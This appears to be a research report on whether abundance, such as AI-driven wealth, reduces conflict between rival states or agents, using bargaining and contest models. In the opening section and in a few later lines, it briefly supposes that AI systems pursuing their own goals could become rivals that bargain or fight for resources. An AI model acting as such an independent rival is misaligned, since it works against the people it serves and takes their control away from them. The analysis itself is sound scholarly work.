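# Does material abundance reduce conflict between powerful agents?

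## What abundance, conflict and a bargain are

Political thinkers have long asked whether wealth makes powerful rivals more peaceful, and people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to multiply the world's resources are asking it again. The rivals are usually states, but they could also be armed groups or, in time, AI systems that pursue their own goals. Any of these is a "powerful agent" if it can seriously harm the others. "Conflict" means a struggle over who gets what that harms the rivals or uses up their resources, such as a war, a campaign of sabotage or an arms race. Two governments that only exchange letters about a disputed border are not in conflict.

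One answer is that people and states fight because resources are scarce, so abundance should bring peace. A recent example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes life after superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has made human labour unnecessary. According to Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*, such a future would end the need to fight over scarce resources. AI would supply "an enormously big pie", and people with a windfall find it easier to be generous than people who have to decide who starves. The article pairs this with a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put two groups of 11-year-old boys in neighbouring camps in Oklahoma. The boys only traded insults and scowls until Sherif limited their resources and made them compete for food, and then they came to blows. Sherif blamed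 scarcity, but he introduced the shortage and the competition together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Bostrom's peaceful future also assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and govern it well. Good government does much to keep rivals from fighting, so abundance would not account for all of the peace.

In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagined that nature gave all people whatever they could want, with no work and no uncertainty about the supply. He argued that nobody would then bother with property, because anyone whose things were seized could reach out and take others just as good. People already treat air this way, as well as land in fertile countries with few inhabitants.

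The rival answer is that people and states fight over rank, which abundance cannot change. A century before Hume, Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel in *Leviathan*: competition, which makes men invade for gain; "diffidence" (mistrust), which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them fight for reputation, even over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Abundance most directly affects the first, since a rich ruler can still fear or resent a rich neighbour. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, partly accepted both answers in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. He called limited resources "a major source of conflict" and said that cheap energy and asteroid mining could remove that source, but that people would probably still want power.

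### Level, growth and access

Abundance here means a large rise in the resources available to all parties. That can mean a high level of resources, fast growth, or secure access, where everyone can get the resources and expects to keep getting them. Writers on the subject often treat these as the same thing, though they may well have opposite effects on conflict.

Hume had a high level of abundance in mind, and this kind is the most favorable to peace. If everyone already has nearly everything they want, seizing more is hardly worth the trouble.

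Growth is a harder case because it is rarely even. If two states each start with an economy of 100, and one grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, their economies reach about 259 and 122 after ten years. Both are richer than before, but one is now more than twice the size of the other. If economic size turns into military strength, the slower-growing state has a new reason to worry, and perhaps a reason to act before the gap widens further.

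A state can lose access to a resource even when the total supply stays the same. In the 1930s Japan got half of its crude oil from the United States and another quarter from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, according to Takshashila's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025). In 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and then stopped the oil. The embargo did not reduce the world's oil supply, but Japan could no longer count on getting any, and that December it attacked Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Dale Copeland built a general theory on cases like this. The theory, as summarized in a roundtable on his book held by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, is that states with good expectations about future trade are unlikely to resort to war, while states with bad expectations are more willing to consider it. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro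 and Debs (2018) argue that a state must be able to invest its resources before it can grow, and that when stronger states restrict this investment, a weaker state may prefer war even while it is rising.

So a technology could raise the level of wealth, speed up growth in one country more than in another, and leave everyone dependent on a supply that a single government controls. Whether that counts as "more abundance" depends on which of these three effects is meant, and a forecast of peace based on the higher level of wealth may be wrong because of the other two.

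### Why rivals should be able to avoid war

The standard tool for thinking about this comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that wars destroy lives and wealth, yet they recur. Even the winner would have done better to get the same result without fighting. So why don't the two sides agree on a settlement beforehand and keep what the war would have destroyed?

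Suppose two rivals dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger one has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. On average, war is worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the stronger side, so it will accept any share above 70. War is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to the weaker side, so it will give up anything less than 90 to avoid fighting. Every split that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war, and this set of splits is called the bargaining range. An 80–20 split gives each side its expected winnings from the war without the costs, which is 10 more than it would get by fighting.

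In Fearon's notation, the whole prize counts as 1, the first side wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. The range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. Being stronger gets a side a better deal but doesn't change the width of the range. If the first side's chance of winning were 30 percent instead of 80, the range would run from 20 to 40 percent of the prize.

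This undercuts two common explanations for war. Fearon argues that the lack of a world government leaves both sides free to use force, but does not explain why they would choose an option that is worse for both. Nor does a state have reason to fight just because it expects to gain more than it loses. In the example, the stronger side expects to gain 70 on average from war but should still prefer a peaceful 80.

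The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it. It also assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that they do not enjoy gambling with it, meaning they like a sure half at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. If they dislike the gamble, the range gets wider. The arithmetic does not depend on the sides being states or humans.

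Fearon's c_A and c_B are the costs of war relative to the value of winning, so abundance can widen or narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If the prize grows from 100 to 1,000 while a war still costs each side 10, the range runs from 790 to 810, which is 2 percent of the prize instead of 20 percent. If the two sides come to care little about winning more, the same damage is larger relative to the stakes and the range widens. A richer world also has more to lose in a war, which tends to widen the range.

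According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, the view of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older view in widely used textbooks. They think the main challenge to the bargaining view is doubt about whether leaders are rational. A related problem is that leaders who order a war often do not suffer its consequences. Fearon thought this very important in practice but set it aside, so his model is best read as a list of ways bargaining can fail even when nobody is foolish or corrupt.

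### Why bargains fail anyway

Fearon found two main reasons. The first is private information, together with a motive to lie about it. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and each gets a better deal by looking tougher than it is. If the weaker side in the example wrongly believes its chance of winning is 50 percent, it values war at 40 and will concede no more than 60. The stronger side still wants more than 70, so no split satisfies both. In general, the range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to at least 100 percent plus the combined costs of war, which here are 20 points.

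Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan struck at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not use this knowledge in negotiations. Russia would not have believed mere claims of strength, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Russia kept refusing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria until Japan attacked.

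The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would have reason to break it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

The same thing can happen between states when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose the stronger side in the example wins 95 percent of the time if it strikes first and only 65 percent of the time if its rival does. It will then attack unless it gets a share of at least 85. Its rival has a 35 percent chance of winning if it attacks first, so it needs at least 25, which leaves no more than 75 for the stronger side. An 80–20 split is better for both than a war, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. Fearon doubted that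 this alone often starts wars. More likely, it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes the other problems harder to solve.

Commitment problems also arise when one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use that advantage, or when the disputed thing is a source of strength, such as high ground on a border. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces all of these to large, rapid shifts in power.

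Fearon's third explanation for war, which he thought weaker, is that some prizes cannot be divided. Only one prince could have the Spanish throne in 1870, and the quarrel over it led to the Franco-Prussian War. But states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, as the United States paid Russia for Alaska. They could even draw lots, an idea Powell took further. In the example, a lottery that gave the stronger side the whole prize with 80 percent probability would be worth 80 to it and 20 to its rival, compared with 70 and 10 from a war. But whoever lost the draw might fight anyway, so this is again a commitment problem.

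These failures can all happen without a shortage. Two sides that misjudge each other's strength, or cannot trust each other's promises, can fail to agree whether the prize is 100 or 100 million. This is the main reason to doubt that abundance alone brings peace. If abundance helps, it must do so by changing how much the sides care about winning or how much they stand to lose.

### Goods that lose their value and goods that stay scarce

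How much they care depends partly on diminishing marginal utility: each further unit of something is worth less to its holder than the one before. A hungry person's first loaf of bread in a day matters far more to them than the tenth. Hume argued that when we divide goods unequally, we "rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich". An agent with plenty therefore has little to gain from doubling its holdings through conflict and a great deal to lose by gambling them.

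No amount of production can make positional goods plentiful, because their value depends on having more of them than others do. First place in a race is an example, since a gold medal would mean nothing if every runner got one. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites the economist Fred Hirsch's 1977 argument that as people get richer, they direct a growing fraction of their desires at such goods and spend more time competing for them. Bostrom replies in the same article that some of this competition is a failure of coordination, and that everyone would gain if all agreed to stop. That may be right, but an agreement to stop competing for rank is another bargain that somebody would have reason to break. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, adds that technology also cannot give everyone control over other people, and argues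 that Bostrom mentions both limits but underplays them.

This report first examines four mechanisms. A larger total may make a safe share more attractive than a fight for the whole, an argument that Eric Drexler has applied to AI. Growth may also pay for more weapons or upset the balance of power, and rivalry over rank may persist at any level of wealth. The report then reviews the historical evidence on wars between states, followed by the evidence on scarcity and sudden windfalls within countries. After that, it considers three cases from the age of AI: AI systems that might settle for a share, states that hold advanced AI, and the resources of space.

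## When a larger total makes sharing better than fighting

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous wealth from AI would give rivals a strong reason to share it. He calls this idea "Paretotopian goal alignment". Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future is one that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler thinks rivals who saw such a future within reach would begin to share the goal of reaching it.

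### Half of a much larger total

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2024) begins with two actors who divide a fixed quantity of resources, so that one can gain only what the other loses. Suppose each holds half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50 percent and one side takes 90 percent of it, the other is left with 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each side 500. If one side instead takes 90 percent, it gets 900 and the other gets 100, which is still 200 times what it had before. Both 500 and 900 are far more than either side has now, and Drexler argues that the difference between them is not worth a fight.

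To put numbers on this, he measures the value of resources to an actor by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. In an earlier talk with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) adopted the rule only "for illustrative purposes". With natural logarithms, an even split that takes an actor from 0.5 to 500 is worth 6.91, and a grab that takes it from 0.5 to 900 is worth 7.50, so the even split brings 92 percent of the benefit of the grab. If the total grows by only 50 percent, an even split brings 41 percent of the benefit of the grab.

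The grab may also fail. Suppose a side that tries for 90 percent and loses ends up with the 0.5 it has today. With 50 percent growth, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 41 percent. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92 percent. A war between great powers could leave the loser with much less than it has now, which would make the grab even less worthwhile.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They suggest that leaders who knew what AI could bring might care more about increasing the total than about getting a slightly larger share of it. They argue that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. They add that the two countries would have to agree to share before either developed superintelligence,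 because afterwards the country that got there first would have no incentive to do so.

### The gap that does not shrink

With logarithmic utility, raising a side's share from 50 to 90 percent adds ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = ln 1.8 = 0.59 to its utility, whether the total is 1 or 1,000. Abundance therefore doesn't make winning any less valuable. If the total grows from 1 to 1,000 and is split evenly, each side gains 6.91, which is much more than 0.59. But that comparison should affect a decision only if fighting puts the 6.91 at risk.

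Drexler saw part of this difficulty. In a note, he compares a person who might go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 with a person who is about to receive either $100 million or $200 million. The logarithmic rule gives both differences the same value, although most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that an outcome's value depends on the position from which people view it, and that his argument works only if decision-makers face the whole expansion as "in effect a single-step decision".

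A simpler conclusion is that the logarithm doesn't flatten quickly enough. Economists measure this flattening with an index of relative risk aversion. At 0, utility is linear, so each unit is worth as much as the one before. At 1 it is logarithmic, and above 1 it flattens faster. With an index of 2, the person on $100,000 values a doubling 1,000 times as much as the person who expects $100 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually have an index above 1 and that the US government's guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4.

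Drexler's point about a single step still matters because ordinary growth is slow. He puts world growth at about 3.5 percent a year, a rate at which a 50 percent increase takes 12 years and a thousandfold increase takes 200. Leaders who plan ten years ahead would face a series of contests over totals that had barely changed since the last one, and in each contest 90 percent would look much better than half. They would never face his choice between 500 and 900. He thinks AI could bring the whole expansion within the time that leaders plan for.

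### What the loser has left

A larger total makes sharing better than fighting only if other conditions also hold, as a small example shows. Two equal rivals each hold 1 unit, so the total T is 2, and a thousandfold expansion would raise it to 2,000. They can agree on a split or fight. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets 0.9T.

Suppose first that the loser always ends up with 0.1, a tenth of what it has today. With logarithmic utility, fighting has an expected utility of ½ ln(0.9T) + ½ ln(0.1), the same as having 0.3√T for certain. Dividing 0.3√T by T gives the smallest share that a side would accept instead of fighting. This share is 21 percent when T is 2, 6.7 percent when T is 20, and only 0.7 percent when T is 2,000, though that is still more than 13 times what the side has today. Drexler's conclusion holds strongly in this case.

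If the loser instead keeps 5 percent of the total, the smallest share each side will accept is the square root of 0.9 × 0.05, or about 21 percent, at every T. The loser keeps 0.1 when T is 2, as before, and 100 when T is 2,000. Making both rivals a thousand times richer therefore doesn't change their willingness to fight.

With linear utility, the same war is worth 0.475T on average, so neither side accepts less than 47.5 percent, whatever the total. If the loser gets a fixed 0.1, the smallest acceptable share falls only to 45 percent at T = 2,000. If the winner instead takes everything and the war costs each side a fixed 0.1, abundance makes things worse, as it did when the prize grew from 100 to 1,000 in the earlier example. The smallest share each side accepts then rises from 45 percent at T = 2 to 49.995 percent at T = 2,000.

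The table also shows how confident of winning a side would have to be to prefer war to an even split. This matters because rivals often misjudge their strength.

| Utility and war | Smallest acceptable share, T = 2 | Smallest acceptable share, T = 2,000 | Confidence needed to refuse half, T = 2 | Confidence needed to refuse half, T = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic; loser keeps 0.1 | 21% | 0.7% | 80% | 94% |
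| Logarithmic; loser keeps 5% of T | 21% | 21% | 80% | 80% |
| Linear; loser keeps 5% of T | 47.5% | 47.5% | 53% | 53% |
| Linear; war costs each side 0.1 | 45% | 49.995% | 55% | 50.005% |

When the loser falls to a fixed low point, two rivals have to be extremely overconfident about winning to reject half of a large total. With linear utility and a fixed cost of war, slight overconfidence is enough to make them reject it. A bargaining range still exists in that case, but it is a hundredth of a percentage point wide.

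Abundance could bring peace on very unequal terms, which the weaker party might hate but still prefer to war. With logarithmic utility, a total of 2,000 and a loser who keeps 0.1, both sides prefer any split between 0.7 and 99.3 percent to war. A rival who would accept 0.7 percent has little reason to resist a greedy demand. This gives a reason to doubt Drexler's expectation that rivals will aim for shares that look reasonably fair to everyone because greedy demands provoke resistance.

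### When everything grows together

The rows that don't change with T follow from a general result. If an agent's relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, and every possible outcome grows in proportion to the total, abundance doesn't affect its choice between sharing and fighting. When the index of relative risk aversion, γ, is not 1, the utility of holding c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so multiplying every outcome by 1,000 multiplies every utility by the same positive number. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and multiplying every outcome by 1,000 adds the same amount to every utility. In both cases, the agent ranks its options as before.

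Greater risk aversion makes a side more peaceful, but it does so at every level of wealth. If the loser keeps 5 percent of the total, a side with a risk-aversion index of 1.4 accepts 14 percent instead of fighting, and a side with an index of 2 accepts 9.5 percent. Fearon pointed out that risk aversion creates a bargaining range even when war costs nothing. In the example, a side with logarithmic utility would still accept 22 percent if war destroyed nothing and left the winner with 95 percent and the loser with 5. Most of the bargaining range in this example therefore comes from the fear of losing, and very little from the damage.

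Abundance therefore helps only if something fails to grow in proportion to the total. The clearest candidate is the worst outcome of a fight. Death is equally final for a rich ruler and a poor one, and a nuclear war could leave a country with less than it has today however much it might have gained. With an index of 1.4 and a loser who always falls to 0.1, the smallest acceptable share drops from 14 percent at T = 2 to 0.03 percent at T = 2,000.

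MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that as people get richer, they are willing to give up a growing fraction of their wealth to avoid catastrophic losses. This is true of losses like death, but not of losing half of one's wealth if relative risk aversion stays constant. A billionaire and a shopkeeper with the same relative risk aversion would give up the same fraction of their wealth to avoid losing half of it.

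Losing a conflict in a very rich world may not be a fixed catastrophe. In Drexler's example, the side that gets only 10 percent is still two hundred times richer than it is today, which he uses to show that an unequal outcome need not be terrible for the poorer party. But that would also make losing a conflict less frightening, and the fear of losing is what makes both sides accept a modest share. His argument is strongest if defeat means death, ruin or subjection, and weaker if the defeated go on to live comfortably under the winner.

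People can accept a risk of death if the only way to become rich is dangerous. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2024) models people who must decide whether to use an AI that raises consumption enormously but may kill everyone. With logarithmic utility, they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. With a risk-aversion index of 2 or more, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed, and people become very cautious. Drexler's rivals, by contrast, can have the wealth without the gamble. If a government thinks it can get rich only by racing ahead with a dangerous technology, the size of the prize may encourage it to take the risk.

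An agent's demand also stops growing in proportion to the total if its goals can be fully met. Suppose an agent values each unit equally up to 10 and values nothing beyond that. If the loser of a fight keeps 0.1 units, this agent demands 47.5 percent of the total when T is 2, because it values every unit it could win. When T is 2,000, it accepts 0.25 percent. Drexler lists such satiable desires among the reasons to expect goals to align. It is unknown how many powerful agents have them, and for AI systems the answer depends on training.

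Finally, war may destroy a larger fraction of wealth as wealth grows. In the extreme case, fighting prevents the expansion altogether, so the winner gets 90 percent of the old total of 2 and the loser keeps 0.1. Even a side with linear utility would then accept less than 0.05 percent of 2,000 rather than fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this when they say that a small share of a pie that rivals enlarge safely could be more than a state should expect to get from winning the competition. This version of the argument is the most robust because it doesn't assume diminishing returns, but it depends on the war coming early enough to stop the growth. Once the factories and power plants exist, an attacker may hope to capture them intact, and destruction would deter less if the economy could rebuild within months.

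### Gamblers and limitless causes

Everything so far assumes that leaders don't enjoy risk. Fearon compared leaders who do to compulsive gamblers, who accept one bet after another until they have lost their states and their regimes. He doubted that many leaders have been like this, though he thought Hitler might have been. In separate work on bargaining over sources of power, he called the assumption that states don't seek risk "probably unproblematic in most applications".

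A larger total doesn't make a risk-seeking leader accept a smaller share. Suppose a leader values holdings by their square, so that twice as much is worth four times as much. If the loser of a fight keeps 5 percent of the total, this leader refuses any share below 64 percent, however large the total T is. Two such leaders can never agree, because each wants more than half. One such leader can still make a deal with a cautious rival who has logarithmic utility and accepts 21 percent. If defeat would instead leave the cautious rival with a fixed 0.1, a larger total widens the range of possible deals, but only because the cautious rival becomes willing to give up nearly everything.

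*The Puzzle of War*, a forum post that introduces Fearon's theory, adds honour, hatred and sacred values to the reasons rational leaders might fight. A leader who would not give up a holy city at any price will not do so when money becomes plentiful.

Another objection is that some values never level off. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a forum post about what the best possible future would be, describes an example from moral philosophy. On the total view, the value of the future is the sum of the welfare of everyone who lives in it, so a small population of very happy people misses almost all the possible value. Anyone who believes this, and thinks that twice the resources could support twice as many people, has linear utility. To them, the step from 500 to 900 is worth a thousand times the step from 0.5 to 0.9. In the earlier test, where a failed grab leaves a side with the 0.5 it has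 today, the chance of success needed to justify trying for 90 percent of the thousandfold total would be 56 percent instead of 92 percent.

Most leaders probably want comfort and safety for themselves and their people, and also want to advance some cause that could always use more resources. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility plus a small linear part that makes each unit worth an extra 0.01. If the loser of a fight keeps 0.1, the smallest share the agent accepts falls from 21 percent at T = 2 to about 5 percent at T = 200, as Drexler would predict, but rises to 27 percent at T = 2,000. As wealth grows, extra resources add less and less to comfort and safety but remain just as useful to the cause, so the cause becomes the main reason to fight. A moderate expansion might therefore calm a rivalry and a much larger one might revive it, even though the agent's values never changed.

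### Information goods and defence

Drexler also argues that abundance should reduce conflict because information goods will make up more of what people value. A film, a drug formula or a program can serve a second user without taking anything from the first, so a rival who wants it has no need to seize it. This helps where owners share, but a government can withhold a formula from its rivals, and some information, such as a weapon design, is valuable to its holder mostly because others lack it. Drexler admits that people's desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes.

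In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, Drexler concedes that "radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". Two states that are content with their shares may still arm out of fear, because each one's preparations to defend itself look like preparations to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Drexler argues that a rival's vast resources do not threaten anyone until the rival turns them into a means of attack, so states need defences that work and reliable ways of checking that nobody is preparing to strike.

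In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) gives each state a payoff of 95 if both cooperate by choosing defence, and 100 if it alone seeks domination and wins. The loser gets −100, and if both seek domination, each could end up anywhere between those extremes. Abundance makes the gap between 95 and 100 small. Yet a state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, because it gets 100 instead of 95 if the rival cooperates, and a chance of doing better than the −100 it would otherwise get if the rival seeks domination. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose cooperation. By his figures, they would do so only if defence made seeking domination risky.

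Abundance helps here because a defence can deter an attack even if it has only a small chance of stopping it. If a failed attack loses the attacker 100, attacking is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 97.5 percent of the time. Drexler concedes in a footnote that his figures, which count only material welfare, may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If victory were worth 200 instead of 100, any chance of success above 65 percent would justify an attack, and defences would have to be far better to deter it.

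The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage over attack and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) argues that advanced AI could provide both conditions. In his view, asking whether a technology favours defence is misleading because it assumes that both sides build attack and defence on a similar scale. If states agreed to build huge defensive systems and verified that nobody was building many offensive ones, the defences could prevail even if a single missile costs less than stopping it. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an online discussion, raises the worry that there may be little anyone can do in a world that strongly favours attack. One participant replied, using Drexler's point, that a state that can prove its new systems are purely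 defensive can build many of them without frightening its neighbours.

The weak point is that states could quickly switch from building defences to building offensive weapons. Drexler presents the similarity between offensive and defensive technology as an advantage, because weapons makers could turn an arms race into a defensive build-up without wasting their investments. But automated factories that can produce a million interceptors in one month can probably produce a million attack drones the next, and even a state content with its abundance may not trust its neighbour's next government. Inspectors would have to track what each side could build as well as what it had built.

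## How growing wealth feeds arms spending

The examples so far gave each side a fixed chance of winning. Real rivals choose how strong to be, and they pay for weapons out of the same wealth that abundance increases. Economists study this choice with contest models, in which each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting over them. In the standard model, when both rivals grow richer, they buy more weapons and spend at least as large a share of their resources on them as before.

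### Guns and butter

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) set out the basic model in *Economics of Conflict*. Two sides each have R units of resources. Sides 1 and 2 turn F1 and F2 units into arms, respectively, and the rest into consumer goods. No court or police force protects anyone's property, so the two sides contest all the consumer goods. Side 1 wins them all with probability F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m).

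The number m measures how decisive force is. A side with twice as many arms as its rival has 2^m to 1 odds of winning. If m were 0, each side would have an even chance of winning, however many arms it had.

If neither side minds risk, a 60 percent chance of winning all the butter is worth the same as a guaranteed 60 percent of it, so the formula can also describe a negotiated split in which the better-armed side gets more.

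Side 1 expects to get its probability of winning multiplied by the total butter, 2R − F1 − F2. Another unit of arms raises that probability but leaves one unit less butter to win. When both sides hold the same amount F, each wins half the time, and an extra unit of arms raises a side's chance by m/(4F). A side stops adding arms when the gain equals the loss:

m/(4F) × 2(R − F) = ½, which gives F = R × m/(1 + m).

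The loss is only half a unit because a side misses the lost butter only when it wins.

| m | Chance of winning with twice the rival's arms | Fraction of resources spent on arms | What each side expects to consume if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 33% | 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 33 |

This arming cancels out, because each side has the same even chance as if both had stayed unarmed and kept 100.

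If both sides' resources double, their arms double too, because the prize is twice as large and justifies twice the effort. The fraction of resources spent on arms stays the same, and better civilian technology doesn't change it either. If each unit of resources yields a thousand times as much butter, spending a unit on arms means giving up a thousand times as much butter, but the prize is also a thousand times as large. Growth still leaves both sides better off, though they face each other with larger arsenals.

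Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, used data from real battles to estimate formulas like this one. Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, report his values of m as about 0.7 for seventeenth-century Europe and 3.4 for the Second World War. Taken literally, these values would mean that countries spent 41 and 77 percent of all their resources on arms. But the values describe single battles, and most of a country's output is not contested.

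### What armed coexistence needs

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Jack Hirshleifer (1995) asked when anarchy can last. By anarchy he meant a system in which rivals can seize and defend resources and no higher authority regulates them. He argued that it lasts only if force is not too decisive and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into disorder or a hierarchy.

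Abundance helps each side meet the survival minimum. Suppose each side needs 20 units to survive and m is 1, so that half of all resources go on arms. Each side must then start with at least 40 units, and a tenfold increase in wealth would put both far above that.

Greater wealth doesn't offset the effect of decisiveness, m, which measures how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. Suppose two rivals always spend the same fraction of their resources on arms and split the output according to their chances of winning, and one starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, the richer rival has only 1.41 times as much after one round and 1.19 times as much after two. If m is 2, it has 4 times as much after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. These ratios are the same whether the rivals start with 30 units between them or 30 billion.

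Wealth may even raise the stakes of war, through another commitment problem. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a war can change the rivals' positions for a long time, so a side that cares enough about the future may fight even though a settlement would be better in the short run. For example, a side that eliminates its rival no longer has to arm against it. If m is 1, that saves half its resources every year, and the saving grows in proportion to its wealth.

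### Why the poorer side arms harder

Suppose one side has 140 units of resources, the other has 60, and m is 1. Under the formula in Garfinkel and Skaperdas, each side spends half of the average on arms, or 50 units. That is 36 percent of the richer side's resources and 83 percent of the poorer side's. Their chances of winning are equal, so the poorer side, which started with 30 percent of the resources, can expect half of the output, or 50 units of butter. Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". The poorer side has less butter of its own to give up and a rich neighbour to take from, so it gains more from fighting than from producing.

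If the gap is wider, the poorer side cannot match the richer side's arms, but it can still gain. When the richer side has 180 units and the poorer side has 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into arms and the richer side puts in 43. The poorer side can then expect 43 units of butter, more than twice the 20 it would have if neither side armed.

*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) describes a similar rivalry in which the rich country pays the poor one to keep the peace. War never breaks out, but both countries still arm, because weapons affect the size of the payment. If the rich country has 100 units and the poor one 10, the rich country spends 23 percent of its resources on arms. If the poor country's resources rise to 20, the rich country's arms spending rises to 29 percent, and the two countries together have 71 units to consume instead of 77, even though their combined resources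 have grown. If both countries' resources had doubled, the shares spent on arms would have stayed the same. Baliga and Sjöström add that a much larger gain for the poor country would have a different effect, since a country that is no longer poor has less reason to specialise in weapons.

Differences in productivity have a similar effect. With m again at 1, if two sides have equal resources but one produces four times as much butter per unit of resources, the more productive side will buy half as many arms as its rival and win only a third of the time.

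The paradox depends on treating each contest separately. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, argue that the results can reverse when the winner gains a lasting advantage in later fights, such as control of the army and police. Fighting may then intensify as the sides become more unequal.

### Does wealth weaken the motive to fight?

These models assume that every unit of butter is worth the same to its owner. If marginal utility diminishes instead, a rich agent has less to gain from winning but can also afford weapons more easily. Schroyen and Treich worked out which effect is stronger in three kinds of contest.

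When rivals pay for a contest with money but compete for something money can't buy, such as prestige or an ideological victory, they spend more as they get richer. In one numerical example, raising both sides' wealth from 10 to 20 raises what each spends from 6.4 to 14.6, or from 64% to 73% of its wealth. When the prize is money but the effort is physical or mental, as in a sports competition, wealth reduces effort. In an example of this case, raising wealth from 6 to 16 cuts effort by a third.

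Arms races over territory or trade most resemble a contest in which rivals spend money to win money. In such a contest, the two effects cancel out exactly if a person's willingness to take a bet of a given size does not depend on wealth. Under assumptions that Schroyen and Treich find more intuitive, richer rivals spend somewhat more. With a prize of 10, raising wealth from 10 to 18 raises each side's spending only from about 3.3 to 3.6, so spending falls as a fraction of wealth.

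Soldiering may be closest to the case where wealth reduces effort, since rich people have less reason to risk their lives for loot. If so, wealth would discourage war less once machines did the fighting, because money can buy machines.

In *The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) tested how wealth affects conflict among students at a British university. Groups of three bid for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds. Higher bids gave a better chance of winning, and nobody got their bids back. In theory, players indifferent to risk would bid 40 tokens whatever their budget. Players with 90 tokens a round bid 46 on average, those with 180 bid 70, and those with 540 bid 46. In a fourth version, players had 180 tokens to bid and also received a fixed payment they could not bid. They bid less than the other players with 180 tokens, which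 suggests that wealth weakened the desire to win.

This is the best experimental evidence here that enough abundance can make a contest less intense. But the prize stayed at 180 tokens while the budgets grew sixfold. When rivals compete over each other's economies, the prize grows as those economies grow.

### Rivals who never arm

By one count, 26 of 196 countries have no army. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) models when two rivals can both remain unarmed without outside protection. If both stay peaceful, each keeps what it produces. But one side may secretly arm while the other does not, and even a tiny force will then take everything that is not secure.

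When all output can be seized, two equal rivals stay unarmed only if war would destroy at least half of it. In peace each gets half of the total, but a surprise attacker gets everything that survives.

Suppose instead that half of each side's output is secure, and that war would destroy 20 percent of the secure goods and 60 percent of the contested ones. Unarmed peace is then stable if the poorer side has at least a third of the total resources. A rich side can sometimes preserve the peace by giving the poorer side enough to reach a third. If war destroyed only 20 percent of both kinds of goods, no division of resources would make unarmed peace stable, so a gift could not preserve it.

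The threshold is a share of the total, so making both sides a thousand times richer doesn't change it. Abundance would help if it made war more destructive relative to what people own, or made more of their output safe from seizure. The model covers only a single encounter, so rivals who expect to deal with each other for decades may do better.

### What countries actually spend

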